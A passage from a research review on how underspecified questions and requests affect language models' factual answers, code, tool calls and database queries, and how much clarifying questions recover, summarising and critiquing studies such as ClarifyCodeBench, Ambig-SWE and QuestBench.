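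The low reasoning settings may have raised both error rates. Three of the models ran at their lowest reasoning level, and the two Gemma models ran with reasoning switched off. With more reasoning, a model might recall more facts, or notice more often that a question has no subject. The study included no proprietary models, so it didn't measure how often the leading commercial systems ask or guess.

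### Guesses that look like ordinary answers

A model that answers "Of which tribe was this chief?" has to assume which chief is meant. These models almost never stated their assumptions unless told to. Only 27 of the 471 guesses (5.7%) named the assumed subject or noted that something was missing.

Readers had little other warning from the wording. Of all the wrong answers, to either version, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Wrong guesses contained a hedge slightly more often than wrong answers to complete questions (27.3% against 22.3%), but that difference could easily be due to chance. A hedge was some reason for doubt, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, but unhedged answers were still wrong 40.2% of the time.

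The figures on hedging are less certain than the error rates. The two raters at first agreed only moderately about what counted as a hedge, with a kappa of 0.498. After rereading the definitions and rescoring the replies, they agreed on every reply that both had scored. Sadi and colleagues also told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which could have discouraged them from hedging or stating assumptions. The researchers found the 27 disclosures by searching for specific strings, so they may have missed some with unusual wording.

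The relabelling described earlier also affects the main result. Without it, selective risk for the incomplete questions could have been as high as 68% instead of 52.0%. An AI assistant helped find the replies that needed new labels, and the raters could tell from the wording which version of a question they were scoring. The original labels are public, so others can check each change.

### What happens when someone supplies the detail

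In the paired study, the models' questions about the missing subject went unanswered, so the study measures the harm from missing information but not how much asking would have helped. Huang and colleagues instead added details to questions that lacked them.

They first estimated how common underspecified questions are in four widely used datasets. A small model, Qwen3-4B, classified 15.9% of a sample from TriviaQA as underspecified, and 53.4% of FRAMES, a set of multi-step reasoning questions. The other two datasets fell in between. These shares are rough, because the model matched existing labels on only 71% of 855 test questions, where guessing would score about 50%. On 150 questions that an expert had checked, it matched 77%.

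Qwen3-4B also marked some questions as underspecified even though their meaning is clear. One asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a famous Hungarian composer born in 1811. The composer is Franz Liszt, and the model marked the question because the cause of his father's death is contested. A user could easily say what they meant, but probably couldn't settle the cause of death.

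GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the underspecified questions to make them complete, and each model answered the questions the other had rewritten. Huang and colleagues had a language model rate the accuracy of the answers, and they also computed word-level F1, which measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the reference. A correct answer can have an F1 below 1. If the reference is "Manchester City" and the model writes "Manchester City Football Club", recall is 1, precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

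| Model and dataset | F1, original | F1, rewritten | Judge's score, original | Judge's score, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Natural Questions | 37.0% | 57.3% | 58.0% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 34.6% | 51.8% | 42.2% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 75.8% | 83.6% | 84.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o, FRAMES | 24.4% | 41.6% | 27.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Natural Questions | 38.8% | 50.0% | 54.9% | 68.1% |
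| Gemini 2.5 Flash, HotpotQA | 41.2% | 50.6% | 45.3% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, TriviaQA | 76.0% | 74.4% | 84.3% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FRAMES | 37.1% | 46.5% | 42.0% | 54.6% |

Rewriting raised every score except Gemini's F1 on TriviaQA, which fell by 1.6 points. The judge's score for the same answers rose by 3.3 points, so the fall in F1 may reflect wording more than accuracy. This group included only about 159 TriviaQA questions, and quiz questions usually contain enough information already.

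These gains are an upper bound on what clarification could achieve, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, because the rewriting models saw the reference answers. They were instructed to write a question that the reference answer would settle "without dispute". For the question about Liszt's father, a rewrite that named the disease would make the question much easier for the answering model. A rewrite can also repair a flawed question in a way that no user would. One TriviaQA question asks who wrote the piece known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride". These are different pieces, the first by Mendelssohn and the second by Wagner. Only Mendelssohn counts as correct, and Gemini answered Wagner. A rewriting model that knows the expected answer can drop the second title.

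Even with this help, the models' judge scores on the rewritten FRAMES questions were only 51.5% and 54.6%. Some of the rewrites may still have been unclear, but many of the remaining errors probably came from missing knowledge or faulty reasoning.

In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on models that take both images and text. They collected 653 questions with pictures from Korean online communities, such as a photo of a ceiling fitting with the question "How do I remove this?" GPT-5.1 rewrote each question to include what the user had left out, and people checked the rewrites. Answers earned credit for each of up to five criteria they met. The rewrites raised GPT-5's average score from 48.0% to 57.6%, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano's from 21.2% to 43.0%. On 100 English questions, four models gained only 3.2 to 6.6 points.

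These gains may also be larger than a clarifying question would achieve. The rewrites described parts of the image, so the model had less to recognise, and the instructions let GPT-5.1 look up names implied by the accepted answer. A user asking about a video game would know its title, but someone who wants help identifying a part may not know what it's called.

Web search alone delivered nearly 80% of the improvement that rewriting did. With search, GPT-5 scored 55.6% on the original questions, two points less than it scored on the rewritten questions without search. Choi and colleagues conclude that search can't make up for what users leave unsaid, but that is true only of the two-point gap. Search may have helped with different questions than rewriting did, since using both brought the score to 59.7%.

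### Supplying a detail and obtaining it by asking

In all these rewriting experiments, the rewritten question already contains the missing detail. When the detail has to come from a user, the model must notice that it is missing and ask a useful question, the user must know the answer and give it correctly, and the model must apply the reply. A failure at any of these steps reduces the gain.

Figures from different studies, taken together, show how much of the potential gain from clarification can be lost. Suppose that supplying the missing detail raises accuracy on underspecified questions by 20 points, about as much as rewriting raised GPT-4o's F1 on Natural Questions. Suppose also that the model asks a clarifying question 34% of the time, as in the paired study, that 84% of its questions are useful, as in the CLAM experiment, and that users answer 95% of those correctly, as in one of the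 product-search studies. If a failure at any step leaves accuracy unchanged, the gain is 20 × 0.34 × 0.84 × 0.95, or about 5 points.

This estimate uses figures from different models and tasks, so it isn't a forecast. On the same assumptions, a model that asked about every underspecified question would gain about 16 points. The gain is limited most by how often the model asks, which developers can change through training or instructions.

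Asking the user a clarifying question can also yield more information than rewriting the question, because users sometimes volunteer other details, while a rewritten question contains only what the reference answer requires.

### Well-cited answers to a different question

Wen and colleagues found that vaguer questions made research reports less useful but did not significantly change citation precision. On ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, removing all the important details cut the score for meeting the user's needs from 0.84 to 0.33 for Tongyi DeepResearch, from 0.79 to 0.29 for DR Tulu, and from 0.61 to 0.22 for GPT-5.4. On the study's other two benchmarks, scores fell by between 26% and 53%. Removing a question's scope or technical terms usually did more harm than removing preferences about the answer.

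Wen and colleagues tested a question about the benefits and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When they removed the reference to tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people coughing up blood from their lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. That report could be entirely accurate and still mislead a doctor who had meant tonsil surgery and assumed the findings applied to their patient.

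The agents' searches suggest how this happens. When details were missing, a smaller share of the words in their search queries came from the user's question, and a larger share couldn't be traced to the question, earlier searches or retrieved documents. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents filled the gaps from what they had learned in training. The agents also found more new documents but didn't make more use of them in later searches.

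In three of the four types of vague question, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of missing information. This doesn't show that stating assumptions is harmful, because agents may have noticed mainly the largest gaps, where any assumption was likely to be wrong.

Missing information barely changed citation precision, which was already low. Even when nothing was missing, about half of the documents DR Tulu cited and three in ten of those GPT-5.4 cited didn't support the claims attached to them, according to the judging model.

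Apart from the fact that a cited source can be wrong, there are several reasons why steady precision doesn't show that every claim was true, or even that vagueness caused no new false claims:

- Precision is a ratio, so the number of unsupported claims can grow if a report cites more documents.
- The comparison includes only questions for which the agent wrote a report with at least one citation both times. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on about 13% of the vaguest questions in these benchmarks, so some of the most ambiguous cases dropped out.
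- A result that isn't statistically significant may still hide a real change. In one of the smaller comparisons, a rise of 4.7 points wasn't significant either.

In the body of their paper, Wen and colleagues report "no evidence of increased hallucination among cited claims", a more careful wording of the conclusion than the one in their summary of findings.

### Errors that vagueness hides

More complete questions can also expose other kinds of error. Choi and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures of six models by type, counting an answer as a failure if it missed any part of the criteria. Rewriting the questions reduced the failures from 3,164 to 2,834, but the share that involved looking at the wrong part of the image or misreading it rose from 5.2% to 16.6%.

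In one case, a model answered the original question vaguely, giving a Chinese character's pronunciation but leaving out other details. Given the rewritten question, it attempted a specific answer and misread the character. Both replies failed, but only the second clearly contained a hallucination as this report defines it, because a vague reply can omit what the user needed without stating anything false. Clarifying a question can therefore lead a model to make false statements it would otherwise have avoided.

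Choi and colleagues argue that the rewrites exposed weaknesses that already existed. They found that 87% of these image errors came from cases that had also failed with the original question, but for a different recorded reason. The remaining 13% were image errors both times. This fits their explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the six models failed on about 81% of the original questions, so most failures on the rewritten ones would have followed an earlier failure anyway. An earlier answer could also have failed for another reason, such as being correct but incomplete.

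The type of failure matters to someone deciding whether to trust an answer. A user can tell when a vague reply about a ceiling fitting is useless, but specific instructions for the wrong fitting are easier to follow and could do more damage.

### Disagreements about definitions and about evidence

Watson and colleagues and Wen and colleagues reach opposite conclusions about hallucination largely because they measure different things. In Watson and colleagues' score, the judging model's verdict has a weight of 0.6, the two measures of overlap have a combined weight of 0.4, and the cut-off is 0.5. The verdict alone therefore determines whether an answer counts as a hallucination. Because the verdict depends on the dataset's reference answer, a well-sourced report about lung bleeding would fail if the reference was about tonsil surgery.

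The paired study's two error rates also differ only because they are defined differently. A company that wants its chatbot to state fewer falsehoods might prefer the rate per question, while a user who has just received an answer needs the rate per attempt.

The five studies agree that missing information makes answers less likely to match what the complete question asked for, but their evidence differs on how much. The rewrites helped GPT-5 Nano by 21.7 points in Korean but by only 3.2 in English. Choi and colleagues suggest that smaller models cope better with vague questions in a language with more training data. They found that smaller models gained most from the Korean rewrites, but in English GPT-5 Nano gained the least of the four models tested. With only 100 English questions, it isn't clear which pattern would hold more widely.

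It is also unclear whether missing information leads models to make more false statements, rather than true statements about the wrong thing. To find out, researchers would have to judge each answer under the model's reading of the question. If a model replies "the Sioux" to the question about the unnamed chief, the answer is wrong for Geronimo but right for Sitting Bull. In the paired study, about 94% of the guesses neither stated the subject the model had assumed nor said that information was missing, so a reader usually can't tell which kind of error the model made.

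## Whether clarification lowers execution error in code and tool use

Checking whether a program works is usually easier than checking whether a factual answer is true. Researchers can run the code on inputs whose correct outputs they know, without having to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. If a model's programs usually pass when the request is complete and fail when one sentence is missing, the omission probably caused the failures.

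A model that saw a public programming problem during training can fill a gap in it from memory, which weakens these experiments. They also measure how much asking helps a model produce what the user meant, so they are only indirect evidence about false statements.

### Finding gaps by running programs

The request "Write a function to sort a list of elements" doesn't specify ascending or descending order. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to find such gaps by running code. If a model writes several programs for a clear request, they should return the same output for the same input, even if the code looks different. If the request is unclear, the outputs may differ because some programs sort in ascending order and others in descending order.

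ClarifyGPT first generates inputs that could expose differences between programs. A language model writes a few, including edge cases, and a simple routine makes many more by changing them slightly, for example by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. The model then writes several programs for the request, and the system runs them all on these inputs. If any outputs differ, the model compares the conflicting programs to find which part of the request they implement differently, then generates a question about it for the user. The system adds the answer to the request, and the model writes a final program. Unlike AssumptionMiner, which looks for assumptions in a single finished program, ClarifyGPT needs several programs that disagree.

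In the first experiment, ten people answered the clarifying questions. GPT-4's pass@1 on MBPP-sanitized, a set of short Python tasks, rose from 70.96% to 80.80%, which means about a third fewer failures. With simulated users, GPT-4's average over four sets of tasks rose from 68.02% to 75.75%, and ChatGPT's from 58.55% to 67.22%. These models are from 2023, and newer ones may gain more or less.

Disagreement between programs is an imperfect sign of ambiguity, just as disagreement between factual answers is. Two programs can differ because one has a bug, in which case the user gets a needless question. And if every program sorts in ascending order because that is the default, the outputs agree and the system never asks, even if the user wanted descending order.

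### How much of the loss questions recover

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 419 programming tasks with information deliberately removed. The tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems with hidden tests. Two doctoral students deleted pieces of information from the problem statements, without adding or rewriting anything, and turned each deleted piece into a clarifying question with its true answer. One piece is missing from 199 tasks, two from 169 and three from 51.

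The researchers compared pass@1 in four conditions:

- The model receives the complete request.
- The model receives the ambiguous request and writes code immediately.
- The model receives the ambiguous request and can ask one question at a time, for up to six rounds, before it writes code.
- The model receives the ambiguous request along with the right questions and their true answers (oracle clarification).

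All the models did much worse on ambiguous requests than on complete ones. Asking questions recovered part of the loss, and oracle clarification raised scores to slightly below those for complete requests. The table compares the first and third conditions.

| Model | Complete request | Ambiguous, can ask | Difference (points) | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0% | 27.2% | 7.8 | 1.26 |
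| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8% | 38.2% | 10.6 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | 50.0% | 34.3% | 15.7 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 29.8% | 14.0 | 2.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0% | 39.1% | 10.9 | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 47.5% | 27.7% | 19.8 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 52.5% | 41.1% | 11.4 | 0.70 |

The differences of 7.8 to 19.8 points may be between scores on different sets of tasks. No whole number of tasks out of 419 gives 50.0%, and all the scores for complete requests fit a set of 80 tasks. The 419 tasks may be variants of about 80 original problems, each with different sentences deleted. Problems with several gaps would then count more heavily when the model can ask than when the request is complete, which could overstate or understate the differences.

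The rules for answering questions may also have lowered the models' scores. GPT-4o checked whether each question matched one that the students had written. If it did, the tested model received the true answer. Otherwise, it received a standard reply that nothing was unclear on that point. GPT-4o's decisions agreed closely with human judgment (kappa 0.89), but a sensible question that the students hadn't thought of would have received a misleading reply.

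### Questions the models didn't ask

The tasks average 1.65 gaps, but GPT-5 asked only 0.70 questions per task and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 0.29. When a request had one gap, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, asked about it 30% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 27% of the time. When there were two gaps, Gemini asked about both in 8% of cases, the highest rate of any model. Almost no model asked about all three gaps in the hardest tasks.

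Fang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to keep clarifying when several things are missing, but Gemini's figures could also arise if it notices each gap independently. A model that notices each gap 27% of the time would then notice both of two gaps about 7% of the time (0.27 × 0.27). Several other models scored near zero on two gaps, so they may have stopped after their first question.

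Another score, the turn-discounted key question rate (TKQR), gives more credit for asking useful questions early. Question number i adds 1 / log₂(i + 1) to the total if it addresses a new gap, and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the total divided by the highest total possible for that number of questions. Suppose a task has two gaps, and a model asks an irrelevant question followed by a useful one. Its total is 0.63. Two useful questions would have totaled 1 + 0.63, so its score is 0.63 / 1.63, or 0.39.

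DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest average score, 0.30. A model that stops after one useful question and writes code gets the full score of 1 even if a second gap remains, so the researchers also measured how close each model came to the right number of rounds. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best on that measure too, with 0.50 out of 1.

With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer clarifying questions, and its score on ambiguous requests fell by 3.9 points. Fang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models try to infer the missing detail instead of asking for it. That is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from one model.

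Models asked about some kinds of missing information far more often than others. Three of the five models tested without reasoning asked about two-thirds of the missing units, such as whether a result should be in seconds or minutes. None asked about more than 12.5% of the missing comparison rules, such as how to break a tie. Missing comparison rules may be harder to detect because a program without a rule for ties still runs normally, whereas a quantity without a unit looks incomplete. Some of these categories probably contain only a few examples, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

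### One deleted sentence

In one of the benchmark's tasks, a program manages a stack of 100 cards, each with the number 0 on it. The program reads up to 100 commands, each of which either puts a new card with a given number on top or removes the top card and prints its number. The original problem includes a guarantee that the stack always has at least one card.

Given the full problem, the model wrote a working program that starts with a list of 100 zeros. After the students deleted the sentence saying the stack always has a card, the model asked no questions and wrote a program that starts with an empty list. If the first command is to remove a card, the correct program prints 0, but the second program crashes because its list is empty.

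Even without the deleted sentence, the request still gives the number of cards. With 100 cards and at most 100 commands, a careful reader can work out that there is always a card to remove. Fang and colleagues nevertheless present this example as a failure to notice missing information. A second example, which asks for a shortest palindrome beginning with certain letters, has the same problem. The students deleted a sample showing that "ABC" should become "ABCBA", but the request still asked for the shortest palindrome. The model's program produced "ABCCBA", a palindrome that is one letter too long.

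Some of the loss on ambiguous requests may therefore come from removing reminders rather than information. A clarifying question would still help because the user's answer would restore the reminder, but telling the model to reread the request might work just as well without bothering the user.

Missing details can also make a program too slow. In a third example, a character crosses a town by kicking down walls, and the deleted rule covered kicks near the edge of town. Without it, the model wrote a program that stored a new copy of the whole map as the walls changed, and the program ran out of time. With the complete rule, the model used a much faster method.

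### Software agents that had to ask

The problems in ClarifyCodeBench are short and self-contained, but a software agent works in a large body of existing code, where it can find some missing details itself. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents on 500 bug reports and feature requests from SWE-bench Verified, each of which GPT-4o had shortened to a vague summary. The agent received the full report, only the summary, or the summary with a chance to question a simulated user who had the full report. In the last condition, the instructions required the agent to ask questions, because most models otherwise started work without asking any.

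All six models fixed more problems when they asked clarifying questions than when they had only the summary, with a relative improvement of up to 74%, but fewer than when they had the full report. Both differences were statistically significant for every model. By asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report score, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%. Two older open-weight models, DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1 70B, reached 59% and 54%.

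The figure for Claude Sonnet 4 is less certain than the others. One passage of the paper gives Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder success rates of 46% or lower after asking for clarification, while a separate breakdown implies about 62% and 55%, respectively.

Some of the benefit came from information that a real user might not have. The simulated user knew which files needed changing and told agents that asked, but someone who reports a bug often doesn't know which file contains it. Claude Sonnet 3.5 fixed 59.5% of the problems for which it was told which files to change and 37.9% of the others. This comparison isn't controlled, because the agents chose when to ask about files.

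Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse when it was told which files were relevant (52.4%) than when it wasn't (55.4%). Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that it acknowledged the answer but searched for the same files anyway. A model can therefore ask a good question and barely use the correct answer it receives.

In a separate experiment, agents could choose whether to ask questions. They received either a full report or a summary, and the researchers recorded whether each agent asked a question within the first three turns. The table shows the results when the prompt strongly encouraged questions.

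| Model | Asked about full reports (needless) | Failed to ask about summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 did well on both counts. Llama asked about almost everything, and Qwen never asked under any of the three prompts. The gains from compulsory questions therefore show what these models could achieve by asking, but most would have gained much less if asking had been optional.

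Qwen sometimes solved tasks without asking for clarification. In one task, it correctly guessed from internet standards how a program should interpret two-digit years. It may have worked this out from the standards alone, or the published fix may have been in its training data. Either way, correct guesses like this reduce the measured benefit of asking.

The Claude Sonnet models usually looked through the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find. Claude Sonnet 4 got nearly as much information from about four questions per task as Qwen got from six. Llama asked broad questions, such as whether there were any workarounds, and the simulated user often had no information to give in reply.

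### Wrong tool calls

If a user says only "Set an alarm to wake me up", an agent that doesn't ask what time has to invent one. In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) had ten volunteers write 1,000 instructions for 100 software tools to see how often such gaps occur. Among the faulty instructions, 56.0% lacked essential information, 17.3% contained wrong information, 15.3% asked for something the tools couldn't do, and 11.3% could refer to more than one thing.

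The researchers then rewrote 200 clear instructions so that each had one of these faults. They called the result NoisyToolBench. They compared ordinary step-by-step prompting with a prompt that told the model to check the instruction and ask about any problem before it used a tool. These are the results for instructions that lacked essential information:

| Model | Asked the right question, before | After | Correct tool calls, before | After |
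|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 90% | 48% | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 24% | 54% | 26% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44% | 70% | 40% | 52% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 78% | 16% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | 80% | 22% | 52% |

With the new prompt, all eight models tested made more correct calls on these instructions. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had the most to gain because they almost never asked for clarification without it. The prompt didn't always help with other faults. When an instruction could refer to several things, GPT-4 asked the right question slightly more often, but its correct calls fell from 52% to 44%.

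Even with the new prompt, GPT-4o asked the right question in 90% of cases but made the correct call in only 58%, so in at least 32% it asked the right question and still failed. The automatic evaluator, which agreed with people in 90% of the cases they checked, may have misjudged a few of these. In the rest, the model failed to use the answer or the tool properly.

The test favours asking because every instruction in it was faulty. Wang and colleagues report that the new prompt did no harm on 200 clear instructions. The prompt also contained examples and advice for each kind of fault, so part of the improvement may come from better general guidance.

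### Database queries that run but return the wrong data

Vague requests to a database can be harder to catch than failed tool calls, because the query often runs without an error. In *ODUTQA-MDC*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a set of 25,105 questions about property sales, land auctions and property companies' finances. A database query must specify which columns to read, from which table, and which rows to select. The researchers made questions vague in each of these respects, for example by replacing "green coverage ratio" with a question about the environment, leaving out the city, or shortening the name of a housing project.

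One system checks each part of the question and asks the user about anything missing or invalid. It then runs the query, and if the result is empty or incomplete, it asks about the conditions and tries again. Running the query can therefore reveal a gap that the first check missed. An older system answers the same questions without asking the user anything.

| Model | Queries that run, no clarification | Correct result, no clarification | Correct result, with clarification |
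|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 85.9% | 24.2% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 86.8% | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 88.4% | 30.7% | 63.9% |
| GLM 4 | 85.5% | 25.8% | 32.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 78.5% | 23.7% | 41.5% |

Without clarification, most queries ran, but fewer than a third returned the right data. A user who forgot to name the city could get a plausible price for the wrong city, with no error message. If a chatbot presented that price as the answer to the original question, the execution error could also become a factual error.

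The improvement is large, but the two systems differ in more than clarification. The new one also uses a classifier trained on questions from the same dataset and searches for tables differently, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from asking for clarification.

The results in the last column come from tests in which a simulated user gave standard replies. When a language model varied the wording of those replies, the score rose from 32.5% to 44.6% for GLM 4 but fell from 54.1% to 49.6% for Qwen3 30B. The simulated user revealed a detail only if the system had correctly identified what was missing, so these results also reflect the system's failures to notice gaps.

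### When people fill the gaps themselves

A user can also prevent misunderstandings by writing a more detailed request. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, tested this with 72 people who had taken courses in software requirements. Each used ChatGPT-4o to write a Python program that either suggested meeting times or checked whether there were enough resources for a set of requests. The task descriptions left details open, such as what counts as "typical working hours".

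A third of the participants could start immediately. Another third first filled in a short form about the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints and assumptions. The rest filled in a longer form that also asked for rules that must always hold, things the program must never do, unusual cases, and ways to break ties. The longer form works like a list of clarifying questions, except that the model doesn't choose them. The researchers ran each program on 33 hidden tests.

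| What participants wrote first | Average tests failed (of 33) | Programs that passed every test | Predicted minus actual pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing required | 21.5 | 0 of 24 | +22.8 points |
| Short form | 19.7 | 0 of 24 | +5.7 points |
| Longer form | 11.4 | 1 of 24 | −22.2 points |

The short form helped little, but the longer form reduced failed tests by 47%. The failure rate fell from 92.7% to 31.5% on tests of rules that must always hold, and from 58.3% to 23.6% on tests for unsupported assumptions. Only one program passed every test, so an all-or-nothing measure like pass@1 would barely show the improvement.

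The difference between the groups was statistically significant in a direct comparison. After the researchers adjusted for the task, the estimated number of failures with the longer form was still about half the original number, but that result was no longer significant once they corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.205). They acknowledge that people may have done better because the form made them plan, and not only because the model received more information.

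The hidden tests included rules that seemed plausible to the researchers but weren't in the task description. A participant who wrote down different working hours from those in the tests could fail even if the program followed those written hours. Some of the remaining failures are therefore interpretation errors that asking the researchers could have prevented.

In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people checked answers less carefully after answering clarifying questions, whereas the last column shows that people who wrote the most detail became too pessimistic about their programs. One possible reason is that listing unusual cases reminds people of what could go wrong, while a short exchange about preferences makes the matter feel settled. The experiments also measured different things, since one recorded whether people accepted mistakes, and people predicted test results in the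 other.

### Why answers help less than a complete request

Models may do slightly worse with oracle clarification than with a complete request because they handle information less well when it arrives in pieces. Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete requests into several messages. The first message gave the general goal, and a simulated user then revealed at most one further detail per turn.

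In one example, the user asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. Before the last message, three hours looks like the right answer. But melting removes 8 snowballs an hour, leaving a net gain of 12, so the answer becomes five hours. A model that has already answered "three hours" has to abandon its earlier calculation.

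Across 15 models and six kinds of task, including programming and database queries, the average score fell from 90% when the request was complete to 65% when it was split across turns. The size of the drop isn't entirely clear, because the paper's abstract gives an average of 39%, while a fall from 90% to 65% is a relative drop of 28%. Scores fell for every model, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and even two-turn conversations lowered them.

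Laban and Hayashi found that the models tended to offer full solutions too early, make wrong assumptions about missing details, and then rely too much on their earlier attempts. This helps explain why the loss is much smaller under oracle clarification, where the model receives all the questions and answers before it writes any code and so has no earlier attempt to rely on. It still has to combine a problem statement with details from a separate exchange, and it may give those details too little weight.

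A system could avoid some of this loss by merging the answers into a single rewritten request, as ClarifyGPT does. People can also lose details when they write the request themselves. In the specification study, participants with the longer form included in their ChatGPT prompts only 60% of what they had written on the form.

### Failures that remain with a complete request

The models in ClarifyCodeBench failed between 47.5% and 65% of the tasks even when they had all the information they needed. Their programs crashed, returned wrong results or ran too slowly. Asking the user a question could not have prevented those failures, except perhaps by drawing the model's attention to a sentence it had misread.

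GPT-5 failed 58.9% of the tasks when it could ask questions and 47.5% when the request was complete. If it would still fail the latter tasks after asking questions, missing information explains only about a fifth of its failures when it could ask. For the other models, this share ranges from 11% for GPT-4o to 27% for Qwen3. These estimates depend on the two sets of scores being comparable, which is uncertain for the reasons above.

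Asking could prevent a larger share of failures in models that program better, because more of their remaining failures would come from not knowing what the user wanted. By the earlier formula, if a model has a 60% chance of guessing the right reading, asking raises its success rate by 21 percentage points if it solves 52.5% of fully specified tasks, and by 38 points if it solves 95%.

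## Whether models notice a defective request and ask the right question

A model has to notice when a request lacks necessary information and ask a question that would supply it. It also has to not ask when nothing is missing. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram for a dog, and the owner asks how much to give. The model should realise that the dose depends on the dog's weight and ask for that, not the breed. If the owner has said that the dog weighs 10 kg, the model should answer 50 mg.

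The asking rates in earlier sections don't separate noticing a defective request from asking the right question about it. When models answered a factual question that lacked its subject, or started coding without asking about every gap, they may not have noticed what was missing, or may have noticed and guessed anyway.

### Noticing a gap and choosing a question

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested separately whether models notice a defective request and whether they choose the right question to ask, using problems for which a computer can work out that question. Each problem has some known values, rules that connect them, and a target to find. For example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model must say how many she has now. The rule is y = x₀ − x₁, and the problem gives x₁ = 1 but not x₀. The model should ask for x₀, the number of eggs Janet had at the start.

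In the first test, models chose a question from a list. The problems were logic puzzles about an imaginary person's traits, planning tasks about stacking blocks, and school mathematics written as equations or in words.

| Model | Logic | Planning | Equations | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 96.7% | 84.7% |
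| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 96.7% | 86.8% |

The mathematics problems were easier partly because they had 3.5 options on average, compared with 38 for logic and 46 for planning. A simple search that looked up to ten steps ahead still found the right question in at least 93.9% of cases on every set, including logic and planning.

A model can solve a complete problem without being able to tell what is missing from an incomplete one. GPT-4o solved a completed version of every logic puzzle but chose the right question for only 27.4% of them. The first result slightly overstates its logical ability, because the answers were only true or false and a puzzle with several completed versions counted as solved if GPT-4o got one right.

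In the second test, models saw a mixture of complete and incomplete problems and had to solve each one or reply "not sure". Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o replied "not sure" to between 0.7% and 4.6% of the planning problems, although 41.8% were incomplete. On equations, Gemini had chosen the right question 96.7% of the time, but its F1 for identifying incomplete problems was only 22%, while labelling problems at random would score 43%. A list of possible questions, which real users don't provide, probably signals to a model that something could be missing.

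Li and colleagues also found that success at noticing a defective request correlated only weakly with success at choosing the right question, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.29. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may score higher on both.

### Asking for a deleted fact

In *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, Toles, Huang and Yu (2025) took trivia questions that require several facts, deleted one of the facts, and had models write their own clarifying questions. For instance, to say when the composer of "Persian Surgery Dervishes" was born, a model needs to know that Terry Riley composed it and that Riley was born in 1935. If the second fact is missing, the model should ask for Riley's date of birth.

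A small language model played the informant and replied with one of about 40 facts, most of them irrelevant. A second small model then used the reply to answer the original trivia question. The score, called recovery, compares its answers with and without the reply:

recovery = 100 × (score with the reply − score with the fact missing) / (score with all the facts − score with the fact missing)

Recovery was 41.7% for GPT-4o and 26.9% for Llama 3 8B. A dummy program that just repeated the trivia question got 22.5%, probably because the informant favoured facts that shared words with the question. On a subset of 400 trivia questions, GPT-4o's questions recovered 48% as much as a person's. That person was one of the researchers and knew how the test worked, so an ordinary user might not have done as well.

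The test measures only whether models choose the right question, not whether they notice that one is needed, because every problem had a gap. It also concerns facts about the world, which a user may not know. Toles and colleagues suggest wording questions so that users have to remember little. For example, someone applying for a benefit may not remember their exact income, but can probably say whether it was above the limit.

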